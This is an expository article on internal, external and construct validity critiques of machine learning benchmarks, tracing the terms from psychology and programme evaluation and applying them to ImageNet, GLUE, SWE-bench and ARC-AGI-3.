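# Internal and external validity critiques of machine learning benchmarks

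## How benchmarks came to decide research, and where the validity terms come from

A machine learning benchmark is a dataset and a scoring rule that a research community uses to compare methods on a task, such as recognising objects in photographs. Researchers who propose a new method usually train a model with it, score the model on a benchmark and report the result beside the scores of earlier methods. If the new score is better, the method counts as an advance. Around 2021, several groups of researchers questioned whether a better score justifies that conclusion. They used the terms internal validity, external validity and construct validity, which psychologists, education researchers and programme evaluators had developed decades earlier for judging tests and experiments. The critics did not all take these terms from the same source, and they do not always mean the same thing by them.

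### From a score to a claim of progress

The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four parts of a benchmark: something to predict, a standard dataset with separate portions for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by their scores. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits that the model has to identify. The metric is accuracy, the share of evaluation images that the model labels correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, or some 13 mistakes in every 10,000 images, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

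Behind the leaderboard entry stands a simple average. For a model $f$ and an evaluation set of $n$ examples, the measured error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct label, and $\ell$ equals 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong. Nobody cares much about those particular $n$ images. The quantity of interest is the expected error $R(f)$, the average error that the model would make over the whole population from which the images came. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the step from one to the other: the evaluation data had no influence on the model, the examples are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. The conditions can bend a little. Some reuse of the evaluation data, for instance, need not ruin the estimate, but it can widen the margin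 of error considerably.

All this supports a conclusion about more digits of the same kind. A conclusion about reading handwriting, let alone classifying images, needs further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this reasoning as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, which means that measurements of a set of models $F$, together with the assumptions $A$, yield the inference $I$. Papers that report benchmark results seldom state these assumptions, and the critics of 2021 were in effect asking what they were.

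That year, in *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues laid out the usual chain of reasoning. Someone has an idea for an algorithm, trains a model with it, measures the model on a test set and shows an improvement over existing methods. The reader then assumes the idea would also help on real problems that resemble the benchmark. The improvement comes from an experiment on one dataset, while the benefit on real problems is usually hypothetical.

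Liao and colleagues distinguish a learning problem from a task. A learning problem is one dataset paired with one metric, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's single best guess is right. A task is an abstract problem, such as image classification, that can be stated without naming a dataset. MNIST and ImageNet both represent image classification, although MNIST contains digits and ImageNet contains many kinds of things, including dog breeds. They define a benchmark as a learning problem that people treat as a sign of progress on a task. Leaderboards encourage this by presenting a small difference in $\hat{R}$ as a new "state of the art" for the whole task.

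Careers and research programmes now depend on such differences. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the phrase "iron rule" for the expectation that a new algorithm must beat the best existing score. Liao and colleagues point out that the papers introducing AlexNet and ResNet, two winners of the ImageNet competition, are among the most cited in any science. In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize for protein structure models that had far outperformed earlier methods on CASP, a prediction contest that began in 1994.

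### The Common Task Framework

Benchmarking began as a response to exaggerated promises. Early researchers in artificial intelligence told their funders that they would deliver machine translation or object recognition within months or years. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work had strong support from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, set a group of students to build a large part of a visual system over one summer. None of these systems appeared on schedule. After such failures and deep cuts in government funding, DARPA's staff had to work out whether the research they had paid for had brought any of the problems closer to a solution.

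The Common Task Framework dates from the late 1980s. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, follow earlier historians in crediting it mainly to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA. They describe it as a reply to the engineer John R. Pierce, who had complained that the glamour of theory was deceiving the field about how well its systems performed. The framework combined a public training dataset, enrolled competitors who all worked on the same prediction problem, and a referee who scored their entries on data they had not seen. Bill Highleyman had proposed much of this in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters and had mailed the dataset to other researchers, but DARPA had the money and authority to make the framework the norm.

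Shared benchmarks suited speech recognition and machine translation well. Researchers used to getting new results twice a year could now run an evaluation every hour. Breakthroughs stayed rare, but small gains became visible and added up. Face recognition also adopted shared benchmarks in the 1990s. Before the US standards institute NIST published its FERET database, few developers had reported results on common images, so nobody could make an informed comparison of their algorithms.

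In these early cases a sponsor wanted a machine to do a particular job, and the test consisted of samples of that job. To check a speech recognition benchmark, one asks whether its recordings resemble the speech the machine will have to transcribe. This question can be hard to answer, but it is clear what would count as an answer.

Later benchmarks kept the same format, but their creators made broader claims for them. ImageNet's creators presented it in 2009 as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". It had 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the popular datasets of the day, and one of its creators, Fei-Fei Li, later spoke of an attempt to map the entire world of objects. The GLUE and SuperGLUE papers presented their collections of English-language tasks as a way to evaluate progress towards general-purpose language understanding. The reasoning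 was that a person who knows a language can use it for any task that involves the language, so a model that applies what it learned on one task to others has shown some generality. Raji and colleagues accept that such a test could measure "a specific and potentially well-defined kind of generalizability", but they reject the larger claim. Companies have been less careful. When Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, the company called the result an important milestone toward general AI.

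There is no agreed set of tasks that a test of "language understanding" should sample, and no independent measure to compare its scores with. Psychologists had faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and by the 1950s they were discussing it under the name "construct validity".

### Four kinds of validity

Between 1950 and 1954 a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a test's developers should investigate before they publish it. An employer who selects workers with a block-handling test can check the test by comparing scores with later performance on the job. A test of anxiety has no such criterion, because no one can observe anxiety directly. Cronbach and Meehl, who had both served on the committee, worked out what to do in such cases in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They defined a construct as "some postulated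 attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and they held that construct validity is at issue whenever no available criterion or body of content fully defines the quality being measured.

They gave an invented example in which Test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Using the test to predict sweating requires no interpretation. But if a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, it might measure academic ambition instead. The psychologist then finds that X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The anxiety interpretation now looks good, because a theory of anxiety can explain the correlations that were found and does not predict any that were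 absent. No single correlation settles the matter, so a researcher has to build the case for construct validity in this sense from many results, and needs a theory of the construct to do it.

Donald Campbell introduced the terms internal and external validity in 1957, in work on experiments. Campbell and Stanley made them standard in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), originally a handbook chapter on research on teaching. Enthusiasm for educational experiments had peaked in the 1920s and then given way to apathy, which they blamed partly on early advocates' grandiose claims about how fast progress would come. They wanted to restore the experiment on more modest terms. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the particular experiment, and external validity concerns which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the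 effect extends to. Campbell and Stanley called internal validity "the basic minimum" and thought the question of external validity could never be fully answered. They also warned that the two often conflict, since a design feature that strengthens one may weaken the other.

In 1979, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell added construct validity, which came from psychological testing, and statistical conclusion validity to the original pair of internal and external validity. Most social scientists now use the version in Shadish, Cook and Campbell's *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* (2002), which holds that validity is a property of inferences and never of designs. Even a randomised experiment can lead to a false conclusion if, for example, too many participants drop out of one group.

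An invented experiment shows how the four differ. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether image classifiers learn better when trained on easy photographs before hard ones. It trains one model on animal photographs in random order and another on the same photographs sorted from easy to hard, then tests both on 1,000 new photographs. The random-order model gets 90% right and the sorted-order model 92%.

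Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether treatment and outcome vary together, and how strongly. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points for the gap between them, so a two-point lead could well be luck. With 10,000 photographs, the standard error would fall to about 0.4 points, and the same lead would be hard to dismiss. The laboratory should still repeat the training, because two runs of the same method with different random starting points will not score exactly the same.

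If the lead is real, internal validity is the question of whether the sorting caused it. If the engineers spent a month adjusting the settings of the sorted-order model and left the other model on its defaults, the adjustments might account for the whole two points.

Construct validity is about whether the laboratory uses the right names for what it studies. "Recognising animals" is the wrong name for the outcome if every polar bear in the test stands on snow and the models have learned to detect snow. Shadish and colleagues apply the idea to treatments too. If the laboratory used file size as a stand-in for difficulty, "easy to hard" may be the wrong name for what it did, even if the effect is real.

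For Shadish and colleagues, external validity concerns whether a *cause-effect relationship* holds across other people, settings, treatments and measurements. If the laboratory tries both models on blurry pictures from wildlife cameras and the scores drop to 70% and 73%, the advantage of sorting still holds, so the finding has passed a test of external validity by this definition. But that doesn't help a biologist who must decide whether 73% is good enough for counting lynx. In *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning*, the education researcher Anglin (2025) adapts the same four types of validity to trained models, and external validity becomes a question of whether a model keeps its predictive ability in the circumstances where people need it. The wildlife result fails by that standard. Much of the dispute about benchmarks is over whether the scores themselves need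 to carry over to new settings, or only one model's advantage over another.

### What each group borrowed

Liao and colleagues took the terms internal and external validity from Sandra Mathison's *Encyclopedia of Evaluation* (2004), a reference work for people who assess social and educational programmes. They use internal validity for everything that can go wrong within a single learning problem, and external validity for the link between that problem and the wider task. They have no separate category for the other two types. Shadish and colleagues would treat a test set too small to separate two models as a threat to statistical conclusion validity, but Liao and colleagues class it as an internal problem. They class the polar bears on snow as an external problem.

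*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) starts from measurement modelling, the part of quantitative social science that deals with quantities nobody can observe directly, and combines ideas about validity from political science, education and psychology. One of its examples is socioeconomic status, which is a construct. A researcher who uses income to measure it has chosen an operationalization, a concrete procedure that turns the construct into a number. Jacobs and Wallach argue that computer scientists tend to treat the number as if it were the construct. They wrote about fairness in systems such as criminal risk scores and teacher ratings, but the distinction also applies to a benchmark score meant to measure language understanding.

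Raji and colleagues, who write about leaderboards, took their definition of construct validity from a 1998 methods paper by Scott O'Leary-Kelly and Robert Vokurka in the *Journal of Operations Management*. They call it "an external validity issue" that concerns how well a dataset and its metrics represent a task. This usage would have been normal in 1963, when external validity still covered the step from a measurement to what it stood for, but experimental methodologists have separated construct validity from external validity since 1979. A reader comparing the papers therefore has to look at the fault each one describes, because two papers can use different labels without disagreeing.

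The sources also differ in the questions they address. Programme evaluators want to know whether a programme worked and whether it would work elsewhere, and Liao and colleagues ask much the same about a new algorithm. Researchers in the measurement tradition ask a more basic question, which is what the numbers measure.

Their remedies differ accordingly. Liao and colleagues, like the language researchers Samuel Bowman and George Dahl, want to repair benchmarks with fairer comparisons and better data. Raji and colleagues want researchers to make narrower claims about what a benchmark measures and to stop claiming that it measures general ability. One defence of existing practice is that, although scores mean little outside their own dataset, a leaderboard can still identify the better method if models keep roughly the same order from one dataset to the next.

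## The case for repairing benchmarks

Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 papers in which researchers had re-examined evaluations in some area of machine learning, such as computer vision, recommender systems or reinforcement learning, and found much the same faults in every area.

Liao and colleagues sort the faults using their distinction between learning problems and tasks. A learning problem is fully specified by its dataset and metric, so anyone who has both can compute a score without knowing what the images show. Tasks have no single true definition, and they nest, so that telling cats from dogs belongs to classifying animals, which belongs to classifying images. A claim of progress can therefore go wrong in two ways. Liao and colleagues call it an internal failure when the comparison on the dataset is unsound, and an external failure when the comparison is sound but the dataset or the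 metric represents the task poorly.

### Faults inside one benchmark

Two implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently, because papers leave out details that whoever writes the code has to settle. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. One group of researchers ran three implementations of an algorithm called TRPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal. The best implementation earned an average reward of nearly 2,000, and the next best earned 500. For another algorithm, DDPG, the figures were 4,500 and 1,500. DDPG therefore beats TRPO when both use their best code, but loses when its second-best code is compared with the best TRPO code.

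Scoring code varies too. BLEU, a standard automatic score for machine translation, counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a human reference. The result depends on the longest run the software counts, how it splits text into words and whether it lowercases the text first, and papers often omit these settings. Together, these settings can change a score by as much as 1.8 points. On one translation leaderboard, 0.14 points separated first place from second. A standard library, SacreBLEU, makes the settings reproducible with little effort.

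A faulty test set distorts the scores of every model tested on it. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and 10% of its test images have duplicates in the training set, so a model can get them right from memory. After researchers removed the duplicates, accuracy fell by as much as 14% in relative terms, which would take a model from 80% to about 69%.

Weak baselines probably do the most harm to claims of progress, because they can make a new method look like an advance when it isn't. A researcher has good reason to spend weeks adjusting the settings of a new method, and much less reason to do the same for the old method it has to beat. When researchers re-tested recommender systems, which suggest films or products, they found that matrix factorisation, a simple older technique, outperformed all the newer methods once it was properly tuned. In document search, a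 non-neural method from 2004 was still better than every neural approach developed by 2019.

Sometimes a new method is better, but the paper credits the wrong part of it. PPO, the successor to TRPO, came with several code-level refinements, such as better starting values and rescaled rewards. These refinements contribute more than the change of algorithm does, and TRPO with them outperforms PPO without them. PPO still leads when both algorithms have the refinements or both lack them, but by a smaller margin. Identifying what caused the gain is close to a question of internal validity in Campbell and Stanley's sense.

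Human baselines are no more reliable. When five people labelled ImageNet photographs, their error rates were 8.1%, 5.3%, 4.3%, 3.8% and 2.7%. A model with a 4% error rate would be "superhuman" compared with only three of the five.

Overfitting from repeated use of the same test set has turned out to be rare, although textbooks warn against it. Each time researchers score several versions of a model and keep the best, the test set slightly influences their choice. After ten years of this, the leading models might perform better on those particular test images than on new images of the same kind. Yet studies of MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, the Netflix Prize and more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle found little or no such overfitting. The ImageNet study checked for it by rebuilding the test set from scratch. Liao and colleagues take these results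 as good news for benchmarks, and also as a sign that researchers do not understand their own practices very well. Most of the evidence concerns classification, and overfitting may be worse on benchmarks where models predict a quantity instead of a category.

### Gains that stay on one dataset

When a comparison is sound, Liao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transfer. *Algorithm transfer* is whether one method's advantage over a baseline on one learning problem goes together with an advantage on another. ResNet beat an older network, VGG, on ImageNet and also beats it on CIFAR-10, so it transfers well between the two. *Learning problem transfer* is whether the trend in scores across all methods on one problem matches the trend on another. Scores may rise together throughout, rise together and then level off on the second problem, or show no relation, as in one comparison of ImageNet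 with the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert. Levelling off is a problem for a research field because a benchmark can be a good guide for years and then stop being one while its scores keep rising steadily.

Chest X-rays provide a clear example of a model that scores well for a bad reason. Classifiers trained to detect a collapsed lung did badly on new patients because they had learned to detect chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Most of the training X-rays that showed a collapsed lung also showed a drain. When researchers filtered out the images with drains, performance dropped by over 20% on the clinically relevant subsets.

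Suppose that 80 of 100 collapsed lungs in a test set have drains, and that a model finds 95% of those but only half of the other 20. It finds 86 of the 100 overall, which looks respectable, but it misses half of the patients without drains, who still need a diagnosis because nobody has treated them yet. This can happen even when the benchmark is internally valid. The test set can be large, correctly labelled and free of duplicates, and a method that gets better at spotting drains will still climb the leaderboard.

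Metrics can mislead in the same way as datasets. Human judgement is the usual gold standard for translation, but it is slow and expensive, so researchers substitute the automatic metric BLEU. Human rankings of translation systems have sometimes contradicted the BLEU rankings.

The obvious protection is to test on several datasets with several metrics. Liao and colleagues checked how often researchers do this by drawing 140 papers at random from four leading conferences between 2016 and 2021 and excluding 37 that did not use benchmarks in the relevant way. The remaining 103 papers averaged 4.1 datasets and 2.2 metrics. More than 65% had three datasets or fewer, so a minority with many datasets pulls the average up. Liao and colleagues decline to name a correct number, and a count of datasets doesn't show whether they share a flaw. Three X-ray collections in which most of the sick patients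 have drains would count as three datasets, but using all three would give no protection against that shared flaw.

Based on the review, *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (Liao, Taori and Schmidt, 2022) recommends that benchmark creators look for features that give away the answer, run the best current methods on existing benchmarks as well as the new one, and check that a model cannot do well while ignoring part of the input. On some reading-comprehension tests, models that saw only the passage did surprisingly well, occasionally better than models that also saw the question. For three of four major datasets for finding text in photographs, the creators had tested methods only on their own dataset. The paper also recommends that people who propose algorithms limit their claims to what they have tested, and says peer reviewers have to enforce this because those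 people gain from strong claims.

The paper acknowledges that little theory supports its advice. Researchers have only a vague sense of when two datasets are similar, and the paper lists as an open question what makes one learning problem a better instance of a task than another.

### Bowman and Dahl's four criteria

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) deals with a single field whose main benchmarks had stopped working. On GLUE's leaderboard, the best systems approached or exceeded the human score on all nine tasks. The organisers of its successor, SuperGLUE, asked researchers for datasets in 2019 but had to leave out the large majority, because Google's language model BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of human crowdworkers. Eight tasks still left room for improvement, but newer models had used it up within about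 two years. The same systems failed simple test cases for the skills the leaderboard was supposed to test. They clearly could still improve, but their benchmark scores might not reflect it.

Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria for benchmarks. Good performance on a benchmark should imply robust performance on the task within the same domain. The labels should be accurate and unambiguous. The test set should have enough statistical power to detect any important difference between models. And the benchmark should expose harmful social biases and not encourage anyone to build biased systems. They believed no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four.

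They call the criterion about robust performance "validity", and argue that a clear gain on a valid benchmark should bring similar gains on any other reasonable data for the same task and domain. This is algorithm transfer limited to one task and domain. But they know of no simple test for whether a benchmark is valid, and no way of collecting data that guarantees it. Natural text tends to mix language skill with factual knowledge. Experts write examples of whatever they already study, and crowdworkers write many easy, repetitive ones. They think the most promising route is to combine experts and crowdworkers, with experts filling gaps in what the crowd has written or paying bonuses for examples that avoid overused words.

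Labels are hard to get right because careful people disagree. Most American English speakers would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not imply "Ed ate a sandwich", but some people, including regulatory officials, have argued that it does. About 20% of the examples in several datasets of such inferences are significantly ambiguous. This ambiguity can make a model falsely appear superhuman. If 70% of annotators say no, people who answer honestly match the majority label 70% of the time, while a model that has learned what annotators usually say can match it every time. Benchmark designers can discard ambiguous examples or ask models to predict how the annotators' answers divide.

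To test for social bias, they suggest supplementing the main test set with separate ones that each target a particular bias. SuperGLUE already required a test of gender bias, but most papers that reported SuperGLUE results left that score out.

### How many examples a test needs

An improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy removes one error in twenty, and so does an improvement from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl say that a few thousand examples can detect the first, but that the second requires "two orders of magnitude more", for which they cite a 2020 analysis by Dallas Card and colleagues. A standard approximation for two models that take the same test shows what this depends on:

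$$n \approx \frac{7.85\, d}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test examples, $\delta$ is the gap in accuracy, and $d$ is the share of examples on which exactly one of the two models is right. Only those examples can contribute to the gap, since the rest affect both scores equally. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level.

Comparing two models at 80% and 81% that differ on 5% of the examples requires $n \approx 7.85 \times 0.05 / 0.01^2$, or about 3,900 examples. For models at 98% and 98.1% that differ on 0.5% of the examples, $n \approx 7.85 \times 0.005 / 0.001^2$, or about 39,000, which is ten times as many. The gap is ten times smaller, which on its own would multiply the requirement by a hundred, but $d$ is also ten times smaller, which divides the requirement by ten.

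The hundredfold figure holds only if $d$ does not shrink. But $d$ usually shrinks as models become more accurate, because they have fewer errors to differ on. With error rates of 2% and 1.9%, $d$ cannot exceed 3.9% even if the two models never miss the same example, so a pair that started with $d$ at 5% could not stay at that level.

This affects the cost of the repair. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over \$1 million, assuming 45 seconds per label, a minute to write each example and pay of \$15 an hour. Some groups spend at least that much on computing for one model, they note, but they worry that such sums would concentrate research on a few well-funded languages and tasks. At the same rates, 39,000 examples would cost under \$100,000. Better models do need larger tests, as they argue, but the cost may be much lower than they feared.

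### Why not collect what models get wrong?

When models have mastered a test, one response is to build the next one from their mistakes. In adversarial filtering, researchers generate candidate examples, run a reference model on them and keep only those it gets wrong. The DynaBench project asked people to write examples that would fool a model, and its organisers argued that ordinary benchmarks saturate and mislead. Bowman and Dahl agree with this criticism. They also grant that the method removes trivially easy examples and, at least for a while, always yields a test that is hard for current models.

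One objection to building a test from the examples a reference model gets wrong is that it rewards models for being different from the reference model, whether or not they are better. If the reference model gets 100 of 1,000 candidate examples wrong, those 100 become the test. A new model that corrects 50 of those mistakes and makes no new ones is right on 95% of the candidates but scores 50% on the test. Another corrects 80 but makes 130 new mistakes. It is right on only 85% of the candidates, worse than the reference model's 90%, yet it scores 80% on the test and ranks above the first, because the test excludes the examples where it makes new mistakes.

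Filtering also removes examples of whatever the reference model already handles well, even where the task depends on it, so the test covers less of the language. Bowman and Dahl would keep the ordinary design, in which training and test examples come from the same source, and improve the examples. They also accept occasional contests that compare how hard it is to find valid examples that each of several systems gets wrong.

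### Two cases from 2026

Internal faults persist even though serious laboratories now know about them. SWE-bench, released in 2023, has models fix real bugs in open-source Python programs and checks the fixes with hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

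OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the problem description had serious faults. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. One required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. OpenAI chose these problems because a model had failed them, so the percentage is weak evidence about the other 362. But the faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the whole set, so a model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

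With prompting, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of a problem's text or its official solution from memory. This contamination differs from the test-set reuse that Liao and colleagues found harmless. Reuse gives researchers information one score at a time, whereas here the training data contained the answers, so the reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle do not apply.

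OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it as well, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. An automated review with a final human check had found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers found 34.1%. Even by the lower figure, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. This can happen because some of the tests are too lenient and accept incomplete repairs.

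The other case concerns the software around a model. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs it, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra reached that score on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an ARC Prize announcement that gives its score on the standard setup as 70.3%.

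On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for these changes in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the standard setup. ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reported, that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. By September it had decided to publish both kinds of score with labels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup compares models under identical conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it.

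Both are reasonable to measure, but the choice between them can change a score by more than the gap between leading models. In ARC Prize's table, GPT-6.2 scores 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%, while changing the setup alone raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points.

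## The case that benchmarks do not measure what is claimed for them

A benchmark can have accurate labels, a large test set and fair comparisons and still measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach worked out how to check for this in a paper on fairness (posted in 2019, published in 2021). One of their main examples comes from American healthcare.

Some healthcare providers run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex health problems. The patients with the greatest need for care should benefit most, so the providers want to rank patients by need. Need is a construct that cannot be observed directly in a medical record, but the record does show what each patient's care has cost. Many ranking systems therefore predict future costs from past costs and use the prediction as a measure of need. Predicted cost is the operationalization of need. The measurement model is a statistical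 model of how something unobservable relates to data, and here it is the simplest possible one, which treats cost as need.

But cost also depends on access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees specialists and costs \$10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs \$6,000. A system that predicts both figures to the dollar will still rank the first patient far above the second. When Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one real system, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar predicted costs. Testing the system on new patients' costs, as a machine learning researcher normally would, could not have exposed this problem, because its cost predictions might all be right.

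Jacobs and Wallach use a person's height to show what repeated measurement can and cannot do. If $h$ is the true height, the $n$th reading is

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is the error. When the errors are random and average zero, the mean of many readings approaches $h$. If the person keeps their shoes on, every reading is too high, and no amount of averaging helps. Reliability is whether repeated readings agree, and validity is whether they are readings of the right thing. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teacher effectiveness and 96 the next year, so that measure failed on reliability before anyone needed to ask about validity.

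### Seven questions for GLUE

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects but do not apply them to leaderboards. The illustration below applies them to GLUE as a measure of language understanding. Most of the evidence comes from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the benchmark. One of the benchmark's creators, Samuel Bowman, later proposed the four criteria with Dahl.

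The first concern is reliability, meaning whether a model would get about the same score if the test used different sentences from the same sources. One of GLUE's nine tasks has only 146 test examples, so a model that gets 90% right has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Another has 391,000 examples, yet both count equally towards the overall score.

A benchmark has *face validity* if its scores look plausible. GLUE's tasks seem reasonable, such as telling whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable, or whether one sentence follows from another. The results are harder to accept. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that by July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 on GLUE, while non-expert humans scored 87.1. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the system understood English better than the humans did.

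GLUE has *content validity* if it covers what belongs to language understanding and nothing else. Whether it does depends first on what one means by understanding. GLUE uses only single sentences and pairs of sentences, so it doesn't test the ability to follow a conversation or a long story. Content validity also depends on how the tasks are weighted. GLUE weights its nine tasks equally, and four of them are about inference, so inference makes up 44% of the score. That share is not based on a theory of language. SuperGLUE also weights its tasks equally, for lack of "a fair criterion" for doing anything else.

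GLUE has *convergent validity* if models that do well on it also do well on other measures of understanding. It came with a diagnostic set of 1,100 examples that experts had built around particular features of language, such as negation, scored so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. In 2018 the weakest models did badly on both measures, but the order changed near the top. A model trained on all nine tasks together scored 70.0 on GLUE and 22 on the diagnostic set, while the same design trained on each task separately scored 66.5 and 28. This is only weak evidence against GLUE, since the diagnostic score came from one of the model's nine classifiers. No one had validated the diagnostic set either, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure can be falsely reassuring.

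A benchmark has *discriminant validity* if its score does not follow things unrelated to understanding. One check is to hide the first sentence of a pair. A model cannot know whether a hidden sentence implies the visible one, so it should do no better than chance. Wang and colleagues tried this on the diagnostic set with two simple classifiers, which got 32.7% and 36.4% right, close to the one-third expected by chance with three possible answers. That is a good result, but the diagnostic set does not count towards a model's rank. One of the ranked tasks, QNLI, had to be replaced because a flaw in its first release let models solve an easier problem than the intended one.

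A benchmark has *predictive validity* if its scores predict outcomes outside the test that ought to depend on understanding, such as how often a model misreads a customer's complaint. Accuracy on held-out examples does not establish this, because those examples are more of the same test.

A benchmark has *hypothesis validity* if its scores fit what people already know about the construct. Anyone who understands "no animals allowed" knows that dogs are not allowed. If the leading systems of 2019 understood English better than people do, they should have found such inferences easy. On the diagnostic set, they scored 42 while people scored 80, and they performed at or below chance on some kinds of inference.

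*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people act on a score. In schools that rated teachers by their pupils' test results, some teachers began to teach to the test. A leaderboard gives researchers a similar incentive.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so these questions don't divide benchmarks into valid and invalid ones. Judging by the answers above, GLUE was a fair way to compare methods for classifying English sentences but a poor measure of language understanding.

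### A definition between the idea and the test

In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), Wallach, Jacobs and 18 co-authors extended the approach to systems that generate text and images. Their framework, adapted from the political scientists Adcock and Collier, has four levels. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a term such as "mathematical reasoning". The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition that states which observations count as evidence of the concept. *Measurement instruments* are the procedures that produce numbers, such as scoring rules and annotator instructions, and the *measurements* are those numbers.

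Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to a test, without first defining the concept explicitly. The MATH benchmark starts from "problem-solving abilities", and FrontierMath from AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. If one model leads on MATH and another on FrontierMath, nobody can tell without explicit definitions whether one of the tests is faulty or the two measure different abilities. Researchers have also found that scores on some mathematics benchmarks correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

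The seven questions apply to the definition as well as to the instrument. In the paper's main example, a company wants to measure how much of a system's output demeans social groups, and defines this by a list of linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals. A disabled reader could object that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". That reader doesn't need to know programming to notice the gap, but would be unlikely to notice it if the definition existed only in the scoring code.

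Wallach and colleagues answer several likely objections, including that current evaluations "kind of work". They reply that this is no longer enough as the systems spread into everyday use. They concede that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is sufficient, and that better measurement may not lead to better systems or policies. They argue from the experience of the social sciences and do not test whether benchmarks built this way predict real performance better than ordinary ones.

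### How GLUE and ImageNet came to stand for language and vision

Raji and colleagues applied the idea of construct validity to leaderboards. They took their paper's title from a 1974 *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum's rooms are organized around arbitrary categories, such as carrots and things that can tickle you. Raji and colleagues think the best-known benchmarks are about as unsystematic in what they cover.

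Raji and colleagues begin with the choice of tasks. They argue that a benchmark for a general ability should use tasks selected systematically or from a theory of that ability. Instead, they find "samples of convenience". ImageNet's creators took its categories almost whole from WordNet, a hierarchical database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose. They used 12 branches, including mammals, vehicles, musical instruments and fruit, and the labels range from single dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that 11.9% of ImageNet's wildlife classes overlap, so the choice of correct label is arbitrary for some photographs.

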